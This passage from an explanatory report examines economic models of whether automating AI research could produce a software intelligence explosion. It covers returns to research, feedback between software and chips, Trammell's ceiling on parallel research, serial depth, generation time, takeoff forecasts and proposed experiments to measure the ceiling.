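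The rate of efficiency progress is also very uncertain. Tadepalli's four sources give rates from 9 per cent to about 220 per cent a year, though the lowest excludes improvements whose benefit depends on the size of the model. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs would. But Tadepalli's model does not include experiments, so knowing the rate would not show whether computing power for experiments is a bottleneck.

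### How strong the feedback is today

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress would lead after many rounds of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to accelerate progress without more hardware or people. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research, r
- the percentage rise in research effort from a one per cent rise in AI capabilities
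- the percentage rise in capabilities from a one per cent rise in software efficiency

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. On this scale the third number is about 6.5. They take the first number to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

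Each extra point in a model's score is estimated to have raised productivity by only 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they believe, the gain is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, they would be more than nine times as productive.

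The 9 per cent is probably too high, because it relies on the researchers' own estimate. But it is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the feedback could become strong enough for explosive growth later, even if it is too weak today.

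The second way of estimating the effect depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI copies. Older data suggest that one point on the index is equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more copies. For one point to raise research effort by 15 per cent, copies would have to account for about half of all research spending if the true figure is 30 per cent, and all of it if the figure is 15 per cent.

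More duplication among copies would make the condition for explosive growth harder to meet. If λ were 10 per cent lower for copies than for past researchers, r would be 0.9 and the required gain would rise from 15 to 17 per cent a point.

### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

All these conditions hold hardware fixed, but better AI also earns money for more chips and may help engineers design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse networks of such feedback. They use a table, or matrix, to show how much a one per cent rise in each technology or stock of capital speeds up the growth of every other. Growth accelerates without limit if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback, is greater than 1.

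Two sectors can accelerate together even if each is too weak to do so alone. Suppose that one per cent better software raises the pace of software improvement, dA/dt, by 0.9 per cent and the pace at which factories add chips by 0.1 per cent. One per cent more chips raises these rates by 0.5 and 0.7 per cent respectively. Software's effect on its own growth is 0.1 short of the 1 it would need to accelerate alone, and chips' effect on theirs is 0.3 short. For two sectors like these, the dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1 if the product of their effects on each other is larger than the product of the shortfalls. The first product is 0.05 (0.1 × 0.5) and the second is 0.03 (0.1 × 0.3), so growth accelerates.

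Those numbers correspond to a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.6, assuming the number of copies is proportional to both software efficiency and chips. If more duplication lowers λ to 0.4 and β stays the same, software's effect on itself drops to 0.8 and the effect of chips on software drops to 0.4. The product of the cross-effects is then 0.04, which is less than the product of the shortfalls, 0.06, so growth no longer accelerates.

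Hardware research has had high returns. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that r was about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though both may be too high. An explosion that includes hardware is therefore more plausible than one based on software alone, but it would be slower, because companies would have to build factories and data centres.

### Thorstad's objection

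The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI would lead to an explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and that bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas all count against it. He also observes that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

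The condition λη > β already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which β measures. In the past, the number of researchers did not rise automatically when technology improved, so η was close to zero and growing difficulty was bound to slow each researcher down. If AI copies do the research, η could be near 1. Computer chips are a standard example of growing difficulty. Since the early 1970s, the number of researchers has risen 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about 20 times, so r was about 5 even though ideas became much harder to find.

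His point about linear gains is harder to answer. An r based on efficiency reflects how many copies a laboratory can run, not how clever each one is. Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has probably grown much more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r. But a small gain in intelligence might be worth many more copies. There is little evidence on how the two compare.

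Physical limits also mean that r must eventually fall to zero. Forethought accepts this, but sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the ability of human researchers. Some limits may be much closer than others. If AI can improve only a component that uses half of a program's computing power, even a perfect version of that component would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails.

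## A ceiling on how many researchers can work at once

The conditions for explosive growth assume that λ is constant. This allows for duplicated work but puts no limit on how fast technology can improve, because a laboratory can reach any pace by adding enough researchers. If λ is 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress 1,000 times as fast. Recent models also lack a limit of this kind. In Tadepalli's, for example, research can hit a ceiling because some tasks need people, but never because too many copies are working at once.

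Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Suppose 100 engineers would take two years to achieve a doubling, which is about 105,000 times as long as ten minutes. According to the idea production function, 10.5 million engineers could do it in ten minutes if λ is 1, and 1.1 trillion could if λ is 0.5. A lower λ increases the number of engineers required but never makes a ten-minute doubling impossible.

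### The scarcer of two inputs

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, a paper from July 2026, Trammell adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It consists of whatever lets researchers divide work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets one project make use of more computing power. Effective research is then the smaller of two quantities: the research effort available, R, and the most that current tools can put to use, P. A simple way to write this is

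dA/dt = δ · min(R, P)^λ · A^(1−β)

If a laboratory has 1,000 copies but only has the tools to keep 400 of them usefully busy, the other 600 add nothing. Better tools raise P, the number of copies that can work usefully at once, but inventing those tools takes research that is subject to the same limits.

Whether growth accelerates after automation depends on how fast P rises. Suppose P grows in proportion to A^φ and the number of copies in proportion to A^η. While copies are the scarcer input, growth accelerates if λη is greater than β, as before. Once P is scarcer, growth accelerates only if λφ is greater than β.

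Trammell distinguishes three cases. If P rises at least as fast as the number of copies, the ceiling never matters and the usual condition applies. If P rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, there is an explosion, but a slower one. If P rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

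The table gives an example of each case and one more in which the ceiling rises even more slowly. In these examples, λ is 0.5, β is 0.25, and the number of copies doubles whenever software becomes twice as efficient. The laboratory has just reached the ceiling, and the next doubling of efficiency takes a month.

| Rise in the ceiling each time efficiency doubles | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Months for ten doublings | Months until efficiency is infinite |
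|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 68% | 92% | 7.0 | 12 |
| 41% | 100% | 10 | never |
| 19% | 109% | 15 | never |

Growth data provide little evidence about which row applies. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers was the tighter limit. If so, P was at least as high as the number of researchers, but the data don't show how much higher. Estimates of r are still useful for ruling out a software intelligence explosion. In this model, none will happen if r is below 1, however high the ceiling is.

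Taking the smaller of the two quantities is an extreme assumption, equivalent to σ = 0 in the CES function. Extra copies might partly make up for poor tools, for instance by searching through one another's results, which would make the limit gradual instead of sharp. But if σ between copies and tools is below 1, the slower-growing input still determines the outcome in the long run.

The ceiling also applies only to research. Even if research cannot double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, the factory can still build a second factory. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, economic growth accelerates with only reproducible inputs and steady technical progress, so limits on parallel research would not rule out that kind of growth.

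### Serial depth and repeated plans

AI research has a ceiling partly because of its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. More chips let a laboratory do more training runs at once, but according to Trammell, shortening the chain of steps in each run requires technological advances such as faster chips.

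Trammell calculates that it is impossible to avoid the wait by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result. Even if each weight could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion weights would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Holding them all with today's storage would require a structure so big that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

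A laboratory can save some time by starting experiments before it knows which ones it will need. Suppose a project needs ten experiments in a row, and each has two possible outcomes that determine what to try next. The laboratory could start the first experiment and both possible second ones together, finishing two rounds in the time of one by running three experiments. To finish all ten rounds at once, it would have to run 1,023 experiments, only ten of which would turn out to matter. Each additional round run at the same time roughly doubles the number of experiments. With four possible outcomes per experiment, finishing all ten rounds at once would take about 350,000 experiments.

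The need to coordinate also limits how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. A million of them are useful only if they can come up with distinct plans, learn from the results and combine their work.

The earlier example with 100 ideas has a ceiling of this kind, because researchers can find at most 100 ideas in one round, however many of them there are. If each discovery opens up one new question, the next round also has at most 100 discoveries, but if each opens up two, the maximum doubles every round. The ceiling depends on how many questions are open at once, and how fast it grows depends on how many new ones each answer creates. A field with a few long chains of discoveries can use far fewer copies than one with many short chains, even if both contain the same number of discoveries.

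### Faster copies and more copies

A laboratory with more computing power can run more copies, but better software and chips may also let each copy think faster. More copies and faster copies affect serial work differently. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with four days of thinking that has to happen in order and a six-day training run, for a total of 100 days.

| Change | Length of project |
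|---|---|
| Ten times as many researchers | 100 days |
| Researchers who think ten times as fast | 64 days |
| Training runs that take half as long | 70 days |
| Faster researchers and shorter training runs | 34 days |

A larger group doesn't shorten a single line of thought. Neither kind of researcher directly shortens a training run, though both may do so by discovering more efficient training methods. A larger group may also need fewer rounds, because it can consider more ideas in each.

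If thinking and experiments both ran s times as fast, the whole project would take 1/s of the time, with no loss to duplication. With λ at 0.5, running everything ten times as fast makes progress ten times as fast, while doing ten times as much research in parallel at the same speed makes it only 3.2 times as fast. This difference can determine whether growth accelerates. Suppose also that β is 0.6, and that doubling software efficiency makes it possible either to double the amount of research done in parallel or to halve the time the research takes. Doubling the amount raises the pace by 41 per cent, which is too little to offset a 52 per cent rise in difficulty, while halving the time doubles the pace, which is more than enough. But if only the thinking sped up, experiments would soon limit the pace.

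### The time each round takes

In the idea production function, improvement is continuous, as though each discovery helped researchers immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to finish a round of research, and often train a new model, before it can use what it has learned. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that technology can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount.

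Ord illustrates the shrinking case with an argument by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling then takes one year, the next half a year, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take nearly four years and each later one takes a month. Speed then increases about 4,000-fold a year but never becomes infinite.

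Even with a minimum generation time, growth can keep accelerating if each round improves the technology by a larger percentage than the last, although technology stays finite. If the percentage gain is the same each round, growth settles at a constant rate. Trammell's third case is more restrictive, because a slowly rising P keeps the growth rate from rising indefinitely.

Some rounds are already short. According to Ord, an AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, while better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to stop producing gains soon unless the rest improves too. Forethought considered AI systems that keep shortening the rounds by repeatedly speeding up their own training, but Ord expects the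 rounds to reach a minimum length even then. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report how long their rounds take.

### How takeoff models treat numbers and speed

Models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching people to far surpassing them, usually use a fixed exponent to convert extra researchers into extra speed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, from *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, uses 0.7. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* tests the effect of lowering the exponent to 0.1 and finds that it delays the forecast.

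AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will become superintelligent. The model converts coding labour into speed with an exponent of 0.5, so if AI lets a team do the work of four times as many programmers, this is equivalent in the model to the original team working twice as fast.

| Exponent | 50 times as many researchers | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
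|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15 times as fast | 126 | 15,800 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 16 | 250 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |

An exponent of 0.4 is among the lowest that forecasters usually consider. At that value, a company with 50 times as many researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast, gains about ten times as much from their speed as from their numbers. Even at 0.1, though, research keeps getting faster as the company adds researchers.

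Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a model that limits how efficient software can eventually become. Duplication affects the model only as one of the influences on r. The model can forecast where an explosion ends, but it doesn't separately limit how quickly software gets there.

Newer forecasts give more weight to serial steps. In 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model so that a laboratory has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better software. This made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also adjusted his predictions for steps that the model leaves out. In a quarter of his simulations, AI takes at least six months to get from fully automating coding to matching top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That minimum is a judgement rather than a measurement,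 and it stays the same however good the tools become, whereas Trammell's ceiling rises with technology.

### A one-time gain in coordination

Trammell expects the switch from people to AI to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together, because copies can easily share what they know. Machine researchers may therefore start well below the ceiling.

How long such a jump would keep the ceiling out of reach depends on how fast the ceiling and the number of copies grow afterward. Suppose the jump raises the ceiling to 1,000 times the number of copies, and the ceiling then doubles every year. If the number of copies grows 4.6-fold a year, as the capacity to run agents has recently, it reaches the ceiling after about eight years. If it grows 100-fold a year, it reaches the ceiling in less than two.

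Part of the gain might also disappear as copies learn different things. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that copies of one model can cooperate easily because they can all adopt the same further training and understand one another's text. In a reply, a reader objects that separate rounds of training do not combine well. If a million copies each learn a different task, the firm probably can't merge them into one model of the same size that does all million tasks equally well. A laboratory that varies its copies' training to make them think differently could reduce duplicated plans, but it might also make the copies harder to combine.

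Trammell lists other ways automation could speed up research without adding more copies. Each copy could become more intelligent and better at choosing experiments, and AI researchers would presumably not leave to found competing companies. He concludes that the ceiling on the number of researchers could delay an explosion, but not that it will prevent one.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) is more pessimistic about adding agents. He argues that in experiments so far, running more agents speeds up problem-solving but does much less to help agents solve harder problems, and that these gains may stop. He also reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If tokens measured the number of copies and experiments measured progress, this would imply an exponent of about 0.1.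 But neither assumption is safe. Agents may use more tokens per task, and a shortage of chips can limit experiments regardless of the number of agents.

Naam acknowledges that the data are thin. In an introduction to the essay, the economist Noah Smith mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a possible counterexample, since many people credit it to a large swarm of agents. We can't tell how much the swarm's size mattered without knowing how far a smaller one would have got.

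### Two ways to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring their progress over a fixed period. If 1,000 agents made no more progress in a day than 100, the ceiling for that problem and period would be at or below 100. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the ceiling rises. The period should be short because larger groups that make more progress also reach harder improvements, and researchers could mistake the added difficulty for a limit on parallel work.

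Earlier experiments only come close to this test. METR ran agents on the speedrun but did not have several copies work on it side by side. Zhang and colleagues compared teams of up to 15 workers but gave every team the same total number of tokens. In the robot experiments, fleets of up to eight agents worked until they reached a target. Trammell's test would need much larger groups, a common deadline and enough computing power for every agent.

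His paper also suggests studying past improvements to find out whether people could have discovered them in any order, an approach inspired by the computer scientists Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson. Suppose two changes to a training program each cut its running time by 10 per cent, and together they cut it by 19 per cent. Each works without the other, so two researchers could have found them at the same time. If the second change saves nothing until the first is in place, researchers probably had to find them in that order. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published results from either test.

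The speedrun suits the second test well, because its public record lists the improvements in order and a training run now takes less than two minutes. Ten improvements have 1,024 possible combinations, so testing all of them would take only a day or two on one set of chips if every version ran that fast. Older versions are slower, but researchers could test a sample of the combinations. The results might still overstate how much of the work people could have done in parallel. A change may work on the original program even though nobody would have thought of it without seeing an earlier one succeed.
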